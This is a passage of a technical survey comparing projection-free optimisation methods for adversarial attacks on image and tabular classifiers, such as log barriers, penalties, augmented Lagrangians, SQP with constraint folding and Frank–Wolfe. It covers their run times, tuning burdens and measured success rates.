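Barrier attacks benefit less from these shortcuts. A barrier attack on the max-loss form can stop as soon as the image is misclassified, but LogBarrier and ProxLogBarrier start from a misclassified image and must continue to reduce its distance from the original. They also don't use the sign of the gradient, so the image is much less likely to return to exactly the same point. LogBarrier relies on a tolerance instead, and ProxLogBarrier has no early stopping rule.

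### Measured run times

Pooladian and colleagues timed ProxLogBarrier on one consumer graphics card. The table gives seconds per batch.

| Dataset | Images per batch | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.35 | 6.91 | 6.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 69.07 | 56.11 | 30.87 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 35.45 | 29.47 | 75.50 |

At these speeds, attacking 500 ImageNet photographs takes about four hours in ℓ2 and ten and a half hours in ℓ∞. Pooladian and colleagues did not time the competing attacks, because the Foolbox versions did not take advantage of the graphics card. They say only that PGD is one of the faster algorithms.

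The ImageNet runs in ℓ∞ seem to have been slow because they had more iterations. They had 2,500, which works out at 30 milliseconds each, while the 900 iterations in ℓ2 took 33 milliseconds each. The paper attributes the slowness to the projection onto an ℓ1 ball inside the proximal step, but ℓ∞ was the fastest norm on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where all norms had the same number of iterations.

Pooladian and colleagues also suspect that backtracking is why the ℓ0 attack takes about 20 per cent longer than the ℓ2 attack. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 attack took 82 per cent longer than the ℓ∞ attack. If backtracking caused all of that difference and a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the ℓ2 attack made around 2.5 more forward passes per iteration than the ℓ∞ attack. Backtracking would then be common in ProxLogBarrier, even if it was rare in LogBarrier.

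Newton-type solvers take fewer but slower steps. In Parker's power-flow study, converged runs of IPOPT averaged 168 iterations and 92 seconds on the largest-error problems, and 25 iterations and 14 seconds on the smallest-perturbation problems. In both cases, an iteration took about 0.55 seconds on average, even with a high-end graphics processor evaluating the network. Parker found that most of the time went to evaluating functions and their derivatives. At this rate, a run that reached the limit of 500 iterations without converging would take more than four and a half minutes.

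### What the attacker has to tune

A barrier attack has more settings than PGD, and most of them affect one another.

| Setting | LogBarrier, ℓ2 | LogBarrier, ℓ∞ | ProxLogBarrier, default | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First μ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
| Factor for μ after each stage | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | None |
| Step size | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.1, with τ = 1 | Often ε/4 |
| Steps per stage | 200 | 1,000 | 30 | 20 to 1,000 in total |
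| Stages | 15 | 25 | 30 | One |
| Backtracking factor | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not stated | None |
| Tolerance | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | None | None |
| Start | Normal noise | Noise on about 1% of values per round | Normal noise in ℓ2, uniform noise in ℓ0 and ℓ∞ | Clean image or random point in the ball |

If the first μ is too large, the barrier pushes the image deeper into the wrong class, and the attack wastes its early stages. If it is too small, the attack can get stuck. Suppose the attack in the two-pixel example starts at (0.9, 0.3) with μ near zero. The distance term moves the image straight towards the clean image at (0.4, 0.3) until it reaches the decision boundary at (0.733, 0.3). The model would classify the next image correctly, so backtracking rejects it. The attack ends 0.333 from the clean image, although the nearest point on the boundary is only 0.2 away. A stronger barrier would have turned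 the image along the boundary towards that point.

LogBarrier multiplies μ by 0.75 at each reduction, whereas the textbook practice is to divide it by 10 or 20. The smaller reductions make each stage easier, but it takes eight of them to lower μ tenfold.

ProxLogBarrier's pseudocode is ambiguous about how quickly the barrier weight μ shrinks. Every 30 iterations, it sets μ to 0.1 × 0.75ᵏ, where k is the iteration number. Taken literally, this divides μ by about 5,600 each time, so the barrier almost disappears after the first 30 iterations. Pooladian and colleagues probably meant k to count the 30-iteration stages, which would give a final weight of 0.00002 after 900 iterations. Even then, 2,500 iterations with the same stage length would reduce μ to about 4 × 10⁻¹². The barrier would have had almost no effect in the later iterations on ImageNet, which may have contributed to the weak ℓ∞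 results there.

*Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (2019) warns that gradient methods can become unstable near the edge. In the two-pixel example, the largest stable step size is 0.23 for μ = 0.05, so a step size of 0.5 made the image jump back and forth. LogBarrier's ℓ2 settings end with μ = 0.0018. The limit in this example is then 0.021, so the default step size of 0.005 is safe. The ℓ∞ settings end with μ = 0.0001 and still use a step size of 0.1, while the limit at that μ would be 0.0012 with the squared ℓ2 distance. The smoothed ℓ∞ distance has a different limit, but a step size that suits the first stage is unlikely to suit the last.

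The attack needs enough steps per stage to bring the image close to the solution for the current μ before lowering μ. Otherwise it can get stuck, just as it would with a small first μ. It also needs enough stages to make the final μ small, or the image stays too far from the boundary. Using more steps or stages than necessary wastes model evaluations.

The backtracking factor is the fraction of a rejected step kept for the next trial. Shortening a step to less than a tenth of its length takes four trials with a factor of 0.5 and 22 with 0.9. A factor of 0.05 would need only one trial, but it could remove most of a step that was only slightly too long.

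A tolerance that is too loose can end a stage early, because a step shortened by backtracking can look like convergence. One that is too tight makes every stage run to its limit. Parker set IPOPT's tolerance to 10⁻⁶ and its looser "acceptable" tolerance to 10⁻⁴.

The attack can begin only if the starting noise is large enough to make the model misclassify the image. If there is too much noise, the attack uses many of its iterations to remove it.

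PGD has problems too, but they are easier to diagnose. A step that is too long makes the attack cycle, and one that is too short may not reach the edge of the constraint set. For example, 20 steps of ε/100 from the clean image can use at most a fifth of an ℓ∞ budget. More steps cannot weaken the result if the attacker keeps the best image. PGD's settings also carry over more easily to a new constraint set. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* combined the ℓ1 budget with a limit on how much each pixel can change, and it changed only the projection in Auto-PGD.

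Shang, Mehrabi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response*, also describe the barrier weight as hard to tune. They trained networks to set electricity prices within an allowed set. With a log barrier, the results varied widely from day to day, and peak demand was sometimes higher than under a flat price. They attribute this to instability near the edge of that set. However, a network with a projection as its last layer was also volatile, so the test is only weak evidence against barriers in particular.

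### The break-even point

A barrier saves time when its additional model evaluations take less time than the projections it replaces. Let G be the time for one gradient step through the model, P the time for one projection, and C the additional time per barrier step for the constraint and for backtracking. If PGD takes T steps and the barrier attack takes B steps to reach the same loss, the barrier attack is faster when

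B(G + C) < T(G + P), or P > (B/T)(G + C) − G.

Suppose the constraint limits a perceptual distance, and the network that computes it is as large as the classifier. Suppose also that a forward pass through either network takes 10 milliseconds and a backward pass takes 20, and that PGD needs 100 steps while the barrier attack needs 600, in six stages of 100.

Each barrier step takes 30 milliseconds to compute the classifier's gradient and 30 to compute the constraint's gradient. If each step also rejects one image, the extra forward pass through both networks adds 20 milliseconds, for a total of 80 milliseconds per step and 48 seconds for all 600 steps. PGD would take as long if each projection took 450 milliseconds, which is enough time for a numerical search with 15 gradient steps through the perceptual network.

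| Search steps per projection | PGD | Barrier attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 s | 48 s |
| 15 | 48 s | 48 s |
| 20 | 63 s | 48 s |
| 50 | 153 s | 48 s |

Starting each search from the previous projection may shorten it. If that reduced each search from 20 steps to 10, PGD would take 33 seconds and again be faster than the barrier method.

Under similar assumptions, a barrier attack cannot match PGD's running time on an ellipsoid, because the projection that Kouni and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both derive takes little computation. For a CIFAR-10 image and a general ellipsoid, most of the work after the initial diagonalisation is two products with a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, or about 19 million multiplications. If a forward pass takes 500 million multiplications and a backward pass takes twice as many, the projection makes each PGD step about 1.3 per cent longer. To match PGD's running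 time, the barrier attack would have to reach the same loss in about as many steps.

Tuning can also cancel out the time saved. Suppose the attacker in the perceptual example tries 20 combinations of settings on 50 of 1,000 test images. The tuning takes 13.3 hours, as long as running the barrier attack once on the full test set, and raises the total to 26.7 hours, compared with 17.5 hours for PGD with 20 search steps per projection. If PGD needs no tuning and the barrier settings work equally well on other models, the barrier attack saves time overall only from the fourth model onwards.

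## Which other methods avoid projection, and when are they better?

If projection is too slow, an attacker has other options besides the barrier method. Some methods reparameterize the input so that it cannot leave the allowed set. Others let the input leave the set but penalize the violation, so unlike the barrier method, they don't need a strictly feasible starting point.

### Substituting variables

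Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write each pixel as

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and optimise over wᵢ instead of the pixel. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1 for any wᵢ. The pixel box disappears from the problem, and the attacker can use any unconstrained optimiser.

Carlini and Wagner used Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. Clipping interferes with such methods because it moves the image without updating the averages. They also tried leaving the variables unclipped and clipping only the image that the model receives. A variable can then drift past the clipping limit, for example to 1.3, where its gradient is zero and gives the attack no information about whether a lower value would help.

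The choice made little difference in practice. On MNIST, with one of the best losses tested and a randomly chosen target class, the average ℓ2 distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

The substitution also slows changes to pixels near the edge of the box. The slope of x′ᵢ with respect to wᵢ is 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. Plain gradient descent applies this factor twice, so the same loss gradient moves the mid-grey pixel about 640 times as far. Adam partly compensates by rescaling each variable's step. A black pixel would need an infinite wᵢ, so Carlini and Wagner adjust the scaling slightly, much as a barrier attack has to shift such pixels inward.

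The same formula works for an ℓ∞ budget if the attacker replaces 0 and 1 with the ends of each pixel's permitted interval. It cannot handle a constraint that involves several pixels jointly, so it does not help with the sets that make projection hard. Carlini and Wagner also needed a penalty for misclassification, whose weight they chose by binary search. In the test above, they ran 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps for each attack.

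### Charging for violations

A penalty method adds a penalty term that is zero inside the allowed set and grows outside it. For a constraint g ≤ 0, a common choice is (ρ/2) · max(0, g)², where ρ is the penalty weight. This term is finite everywhere, so the attack can start from any input. For an equality constraint h = 0, the term is (ρ/2) · h².

In the linear model with a budget of 1, the penalised problem is to minimise

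−w·δ + (ρ/2) · max(0, ‖δ‖ − 1)².

The penalty solution has length 1 + 1/ρ. With ρ = 100 it lies 1 per cent outside the ball, while the barrier solution for μ = 0.01 lies 1 per cent inside. Near the solution, the penalised objective curves 101 times as sharply towards the edge as along it, compared with 100 times for the barrier. The penalty method therefore has the same conditioning problem at the same accuracy, but its solution violates the constraint. This hardly matters for a norm ball, where the attacker can rescale the result, but it matters more when the constraints link many features and no simple correction exists.

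Tabular data is the usual example. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, developed C-PGD, which still projects onto the norm ball but moves the rules between features into the loss. It translates each rule as follows:

| Rule | Charge |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a must be one of several values | Distance to the nearest of them |
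| Both of two rules | Sum of their charges |
| Either of two rules | Smaller of their charges |

If a loan can run for only 36 or 60 months, a term of 40 months has a penalty of 4, its distance from the nearest allowed term. C-PGD includes only convex penalties in the gradient. After each step, a repair function corrects the features that break the remaining rules, for example by recalculating the monthly instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term.

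Simonetto and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks for loan applications and botnet traffic. An attack succeeded only if the altered record stayed within the budget, satisfied every rule and made the model misclassify it.

| Attack | Success on loans | Success on botnet traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PGD without the rules | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver to restore the rules | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 9.85% | 0% |
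| MoEvA2, a genetic search | 97.48% | 100% |

The botnet data had 360 rules relating its features, and C-PGD never satisfied all of them at once. MoEvA2 uses the same constraint penalties as one of its three objectives, and it evidently found valid adversarial records that C-PGD's gradient search missed.

Plain PGD fooled the botnet model on every record, but its outputs always violated the constraints. The solver then found a valid record near each output, and the model classified all of these correctly. Restoring the constraints once at the end can therefore undo the whole attack. Simonetto and colleagues did not test projecting at every step, which would have let PGD respond to each correction.

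### Does projection undo progress?

*Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty even for the ℓ∞ ball, where projection is just clipping. Lin, Lucas and colleagues argue that projection can work against misclassification because the loss gradient doesn't account for the clipping that follows. The gradient may keep pushing the image out of the ball while a successful perturbation lies in another direction.

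Projection can undo the progress of a gradient step when the step is long compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. If the constraint set is convex, a gradient step followed by projection never lowers a linear loss, and it never lowers a smooth loss if the step is short enough.

The CGD attack measures how far each pixel is outside its permitted interval and adds the squares of these overruns to the loss. If a pixel's upper limit is 0.60 and its value is 0.63, the overrun is 0.03. The starting weights are 0.1 for misclassification and 0.9 for the overruns. CGD allows the image to be outside the ball by up to a threshold, which it lowers every 15 iterations. CGD halves the weight on misclassification whenever the image is beyond the threshold.

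CGD still uses projection to produce its output. In every iteration, it rounds and clips a copy of the image and tests whether the copy fools the model. If the copy fails, the attack continues from the unclipped image.

With the same loss function, CGD found 0.3 to 1.3 per cent more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD in 11 to 19 per cent less time. Lin and colleagues also report gains of 8.6 to 13.6 per cent on ImageNet, but over attacks that used older losses. Their new loss adds up the amounts by which other classes' logits exceed the target's. The loss alone improved Auto-PGD by up to 12.3 per cent.

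CGD also had an advantage in tuning. Lin and colleagues ran a grid search over its settings for each defence, and the best starting threshold ranged from 1.5 to 8 times the budget. Auto-PGD has no comparable settings, so CGD's lead of around 1 per cent is weak evidence that projection makes an attack less effective.

### Estimating the multiplier

A plain penalty needs a large weight because only a violation can produce the force that balances the loss. With a small weight, the violation has to be large. An augmented Lagrangian supplies part of this force through a multiplier λ, which it estimates as it goes. After each round of optimisation, the usual update for a constraint g ≤ 0 is

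λ ← max(0, λ + ρg).

For an inequality constraint, a violation raises the multiplier λ and slack lowers it, but not below zero. If λ = 0.5 and ρ = 2, an overrun of 0.3 raises λ to 1.1, a slack of 0.1 lowers it to 0.3, and a slack of 0.4 lowers it to 0. For an equality constraint h = 0, the update is λ ← λ + ρh, and λ can have either sign.

In the linear model, each round minimises

−r + λ(r − 1) + (ρ/2)(r − 1)²

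over the length r near the edge of the ball. With ρ = 10 and λ = 0, the first round gives r = 1.1. The overrun of 0.1 raises λ to 1, and the second round gives exactly r = 1. A plain penalty with the same weight would have stayed at 1.1. On a curved loss the multiplier usually needs more updates, but the penalty weight can remain moderate, so the problem avoids the severe ill-conditioning of a barrier with a tiny μ.

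The penalty method doesn't need a strictly feasible starting point because its terms, unlike a log barrier, are finite on both sides of the constraint boundary. Outside the feasible set, the penalty pulls the input back. However, intermediate points may violate the constraints, so an attacker who stops early may not have a valid adversarial example.

### One perturbation for many records

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian to find a universal perturbation, the smallest single δ that makes the model misclassify every record in a training set while each altered record still satisfies the feature constraints. Each record has one multiplier for misclassification and one for each constraint, so 400 records with 10 constraints require 4,400 multipliers, which a graphics card can update in parallel.

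The attack, CAPX, starts from δ = 0. It takes one gradient step on δ, then updates all the multipliers as above. At regular intervals, it multiplies the penalty weight of each unmet requirement by a fixed factor, up to a limit such as 10,000. It returns the δ that had the highest success rate on the training records, even if a later step changed it.

Nishad and colleagues compared CAPX with two earlier universal attacks, UAP and ConAML, on 3,000 new records per dataset. ConAML can handle linear constraints, while UAP ignores constraints.

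| Dataset | CAPX | ConAML | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Network intrusions | 58.3% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| Medical devices | 75.4% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Water treatment | 49.6% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Water distribution | 12.2% | 1.1% | 0% |

CAPX took 2.6 to 18.5 seconds per dataset and was at least 45 times faster than ConAML on loans, the dataset where it took longest. The low success rate on loans shows how hard it can be to find a single change that works for every record.

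CAPx, a version for individual records, also did better than MoEvA2 when each ran for 300 iterations, succeeding on 45.2 per cent of loans compared with 19.4 per cent. With 625 iterations and a population ten times as large, MoEvA2 succeeded on 69.4 per cent, compared with 56.6 per cent for CAPx, but took about six times as long per iteration.

These figures suggest that an augmented Lagrangian suits such data better than C-PGD's fixed penalty. C-PGD had about a tenth of MoEvA2's success rate on loans, while CAPx's success rate ranged from four fifths of MoEvA2's to more than twice MoEvA2's. The comparison is indirect because the models and budgets differed.

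The tests provide less evidence about projection, because Nishad and colleagues used a version of PGD that ignored the feature constraints. For the two water datasets, the only feature constraint was a linear inequality they had learned from the data. PGD could have enforced this inequality by projecting at every step.

### An augmented Lagrangian for images

Like LogBarrier, Rony and colleagues' ALMA attack solves the min-radius form. Unlike LogBarrier, it starts from the clean image, which violates the misclassification constraint, so it needs no random noise to find a starting point. It clips the pixels after every step.

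Rony and colleagues found the standard augmented Lagrangian method too slow, because it finishes a whole round of optimisation before each multiplier update. ALMA updates the multiplier after every gradient step. Its measure of the violation, h, is Croce and Hein's rescaled margin with the sign reversed, so h is positive while the model is right. The charge for a violation is

P(h) = λh + λρh² + ρ²h³/6 if h ≥ 0, and λh / (1 − ρh) if h < 0.

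The slope of P at the current h is the proposed new multiplier. Since frequent updates make this value jump, ALMA averages it with the old one:

λ ← αλ + (1 − α) · P′(h).

Suppose λ = ρ = 1 and α = 0.9. If the model still classifies the input correctly, with h = 0.5, the slope is 2.125 and λ rises to 1.11. If it misclassifies the input, with h = −0.5, the slope is 0.44 and λ falls to 0.94. The attack therefore puts more weight on misclassification until it succeeds, then more on reducing the distance. On one MNIST digit, averaging lowered the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

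Every ten steps, ALMA raises ρ by 20 per cent if it has not yet found an adversarial image and h has fallen by less than 5 per cent. It returns the closest misclassified image from the whole run.

ALMA needs only the gradient of the distance, so it also works with distances that have no projection formula. Rony and colleagues tested it with LPIPS, a perceptual distance, and CIEDE2000, a measure of visible colour differences. The table gives median distances, averaged over three models per dataset, with LPIPS multiplied by 100.

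| Distance | Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Forward passes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ALMA | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1,000 |
| ℓ2 | Auto-PGD with a search over budgets | 0.38 | 0.34 | 5,345 |
| LPIPS | ALMA | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1,000 |
| LPIPS | Carlini–Wagner penalty | 0.47 | 2.07 | 6,658 |
| LPIPS | LPA with a search over budgets | 5.39 | 5.79 | 1,118 |
| CIEDE2000 | ALMA | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1,000 |
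| CIEDE2000 | Carlini–Wagner penalty | 0.93 | 1.39 | 6,729 |

LPA is a penalty attack designed for perceptual budgets. ALMA found much closer images than LPA did, with slightly fewer passes. On ImageNet, ALMA's median ℓ1 distance was larger than FMN's (12.10 compared with 7.58), but ALMA succeeded on all the images, while FMN failed on 6 per cent of them.

ALMA has many settings, but Rony and colleagues kept most of them fixed across all models and datasets. They changed α with the number of iterations and chose the length of the first step for each distance measure, suggesting about a tenth of the expected final distance. ALMA's settings seem easier to transfer to a new problem than LogBarrier's, though Rony and colleagues did not test a barrier attack.

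### Folding many constraints into one

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) approximates the objective by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones at each iteration, then uses the solution of the resulting quadratic program as its search direction. The linear approximation is valid on both sides of the constraint boundary, so SQP can start from a point that violates the constraints and can handle equality constraints.

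Liang, Mitchell and Sun (2022), in *NCVX*, introduced PyGRANSO, an SQP solver for deep learning. It estimates curvature from successive gradients instead of computing second derivatives of the network. The functions must be differentiable almost everywhere, as ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm are. A line search sets the step length. The solver stops when both the constraint violation and an estimate of the distance from a stationary point fall below chosen tolerances.

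The quadratic program becomes slow when there are thousands of constraints. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, therefore combined PyGRANSO with constraint folding and called the result PWCF. Folding replaces the constraints c₁ ≤ 0, …, c_k ≤ 0 with

‖( max(0, c₁), …, max(0, c_k) )‖₂ ≤ 0.

Pixels with values 1.03, −0.04 and 0.5 exceed their limits by 0.03, 0.04 and 0, so the folded constraint equals 0.05. It is zero only if every pixel is valid, so a single constraint can replace all 6,144 limits of the pixel box for a CIFAR-10 image.

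The folded function has a kink at the edge of the set, which PyGRANSO can handle. A log barrier cannot use the folded function because it is never negative, so even an image far inside the set has zero slack. An attacker who uses a barrier has to keep the constraints separate or combine them another way, such as with a smooth approximation of their maximum.

### PWCF on perceptual distances

PWCF's most relevant test used a perceptual budget, for which PGD has no projection formula. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with three attacks designed for such budgets on the 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Two of the attacks, LPA and its faster variant Fast-LPA, use penalties. The third, PPGD, repeatedly approximates the distance constraint with a simpler one and projects onto that.

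| Attack | Violations, cross-entropy | Success, cross-entropy | Violations, margin | Success, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 73.8% | 3.54% | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| LPA | 0% | 80.5% | 0% | 97.0% |
| PPGD | 5.44% | 25.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| PWCF | 0.62% | 93.6% | 0% | 100% |

Violations are final images outside the budget, and the success rate includes only images within it. Up to three quarters of Fast-LPA's images were violations, so an attacker has to check the output of a penalty method. PPGD's images mostly stayed within the budget but often failed to fool the model, perhaps because its approximate projection limited the attack.

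The budget of 0.5 was generous. When Liang and colleagues used PWCF to solve the min-radius form for 85 images, it fooled the model at a distance far below 0.5 every time. A good attack should therefore have succeeded on all 5,000 images. The test exposes weak attacks, but a tighter budget would show more clearly how PWCF compares with LPA.

Liang and colleagues also checked PWCF against itself on 60 CIFAR-10 images, using the ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 norms. It was fairly consistent, but like any local method it can miss solutions. They first used it to estimate each image's robustness radius, then ran its max-loss form with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times that radius. At 1.2 times the radius, an adversarial image certainly existed because the first run had found one, but PWCF missed it for 13 per cent of the images in ℓ1.5 and 1 per cent in ℓ8. At 0.8 times the radius, PWCF fooled the model on 1.7 per cent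 of the images in ℓ1.5 and 6.7 per cent in ℓ8, so the estimated radii for those images were too large.

### How much tuning does PWCF need?

The 2022 paper's claim that PWCF needs little or no tuning is true of the solver's step size, but the attack relies on several other adjustments. Liang and colleagues briefly try ten random starting points and continue with the best. They also rescale the objective for ℓ∞ distances, because otherwise the solver works mainly on the constraints and barely reduces the distance.

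They also cap the loss, since an unlimited loss can outweigh the constraints. The margin's cap is 0.01, just enough for misclassification. The cross-entropy cap was 10 in the 2022 paper and 2.3 for CIFAR-10 in the later one. In the same kind of ℓ∞ test, PWCF with cross-entropy measured a robust accuracy of 73.6 per cent in the 2022 paper and 88.7 per cent in the later one. With the margin, it measured 72.8 per cent and then 68.2 per cent. Auto-PGD measured 68 to 69 per cent in both papers. Other settings changed too, but PWCF's results evidently depend a lot on the loss and how the attacker scales it.

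PWCF accepts a constraint violation of up to 0.01, so with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, a pixel could exceed its limit by a third of the budget. An attacker who must stay within the budget should clip such an image and test it again.

For the usual norms, PWCF was about ten times slower than Auto-PGD on the max-loss form. On the min-radius form, it was faster on average than FAB, except with the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10. FAB is an attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as linear. Liang and colleagues recommend PWCF for evaluating models rather than training them.

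They also argue that general solvers such as IPOPT cannot solve these problems reliably, because the solvers require continuously differentiable functions. This objection is sound in theory, but IPOPT converged in 74 per cent of the runs in Parker's power-flow study despite the network's many ReLU layers. The objection also matters less for a barrier attack that uses plain gradient steps, which can cross a kink just as PGD does.

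### Frank–Wolfe

The Frank–Wolfe method keeps every iterate inside the set but replaces the projection with a linear problem. At the current input xᵗ, it finds the permitted point s that maximises ∇L · s, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. It then moves part of the way there:

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + γ(s − xᵗ), with γ between 0 and 1.

If the set is convex, the new point is permitted because it lies between two permitted points. The attack can start on the edge of the set, so it doesn't need to shift black pixels first.

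For an ℓ2 ball, s lies on the boundary in the direction of the gradient. For an ℓ1 ball and the pixel box, the attacker allocates the budget to the pixels with the largest gradients first. For example, with x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), a budget of 0.5 and a gradient of (3, 2, −1), the first pixel can increase by only 0.1 and the second receives the remaining 0.4, so s = (1, 0.9, 0.5). Projection is about as fast for these sets, so Frank–Wolfe has little advantage for them.

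Frank–Wolfe becomes more attractive when its linear problem is much easier to solve than finding the nearest point. Wu and colleagues, who developed the exact Wasserstein projection, also built a Frank–Wolfe attack and reported that it ran extremely fast under Wasserstein constraints.

The linear problem over transport plans shows why. Each pixel's brightness goes to the destination that adds most to the loss after subtracting a penalty on transport. Finding this destination requires only a comparison, whereas projection requires sorting and adjusting a whole row. The attacker then searches for the penalty at which the plan meets the budget.

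Suppose two pixels each have brightness 0.5, which can be moved to a neighbour at distance 1. Moving one unit of brightness raises the loss by 0.6 from the first pixel and by 0.4 from the second. With a transport budget of 0.5, any Lagrange multiplier between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the right solution, which moves all of the first pixel's brightness and none of the second's. With a budget of 0.3, the multiplier has to be exactly 0.6. Moving the first pixel's brightness and leaving it in place are then equally good, so the solver has to meet the budget by moving 0.3 and leaving 0.2.

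Frank–Wolfe also provides an error estimate, ∇L · (s − xᵗ). If the loss is concave, the current loss is at most this far below the maximum, so the estimate serves the same purpose as the barrier's mμ bound. On a neural network, it only measures how close the attack is to a stationary point.

Frank–Wolfe does not help when the constraint uses a perceptual distance or a decoder. The set of permitted images need not be convex in these cases, so a point between two permitted images may be forbidden, and minimizing a linear function over the set may be as hard as projecting onto it. The *NCVX* paper accordingly lists Frank–Wolfe alongside projection as a method for simple constraints.

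### How the methods compare

The table assumes that the attacker applies each method to constraints that the method can handle. "Kinks" refers to functions such as ReLU networks, whose gradients jump.

| Method | Are the iterates feasible? | Starting point | Kinks | Equations | Main tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes, with an exact projection | Any, after projection | Usually tolerated | Yes, if the projection includes them | Step size, or only the number of steps in Auto-PGD |
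| Log barrier | Yes, with backtracking | Strictly feasible | Tolerated by gradient steps, a risk for Newton steps | Only outside the barrier term | Barrier weight, step size and stages |
| tanh substitution | Yes, for the box | Strictly inside the box | Usually tolerated | No | Optimiser's step size |
| Penalty | Not in general | Any | Usually tolerated | Yes, approximately | Penalty weight |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Not in general | Any | Tolerated in ALMA and CAPX | Yes | Step size and growth of the penalty weight |
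| SQP with folding | Not in general, within a tolerance if it converges | Any | Accepted by PyGRANSO | Yes | Loss cap, scaling and restarts |
| Frank–Wolfe | Yes, for a convex set | Any permitted point | Usually tolerated in the loss | Linear ones, if the linear problem stays easy | Step size γ |
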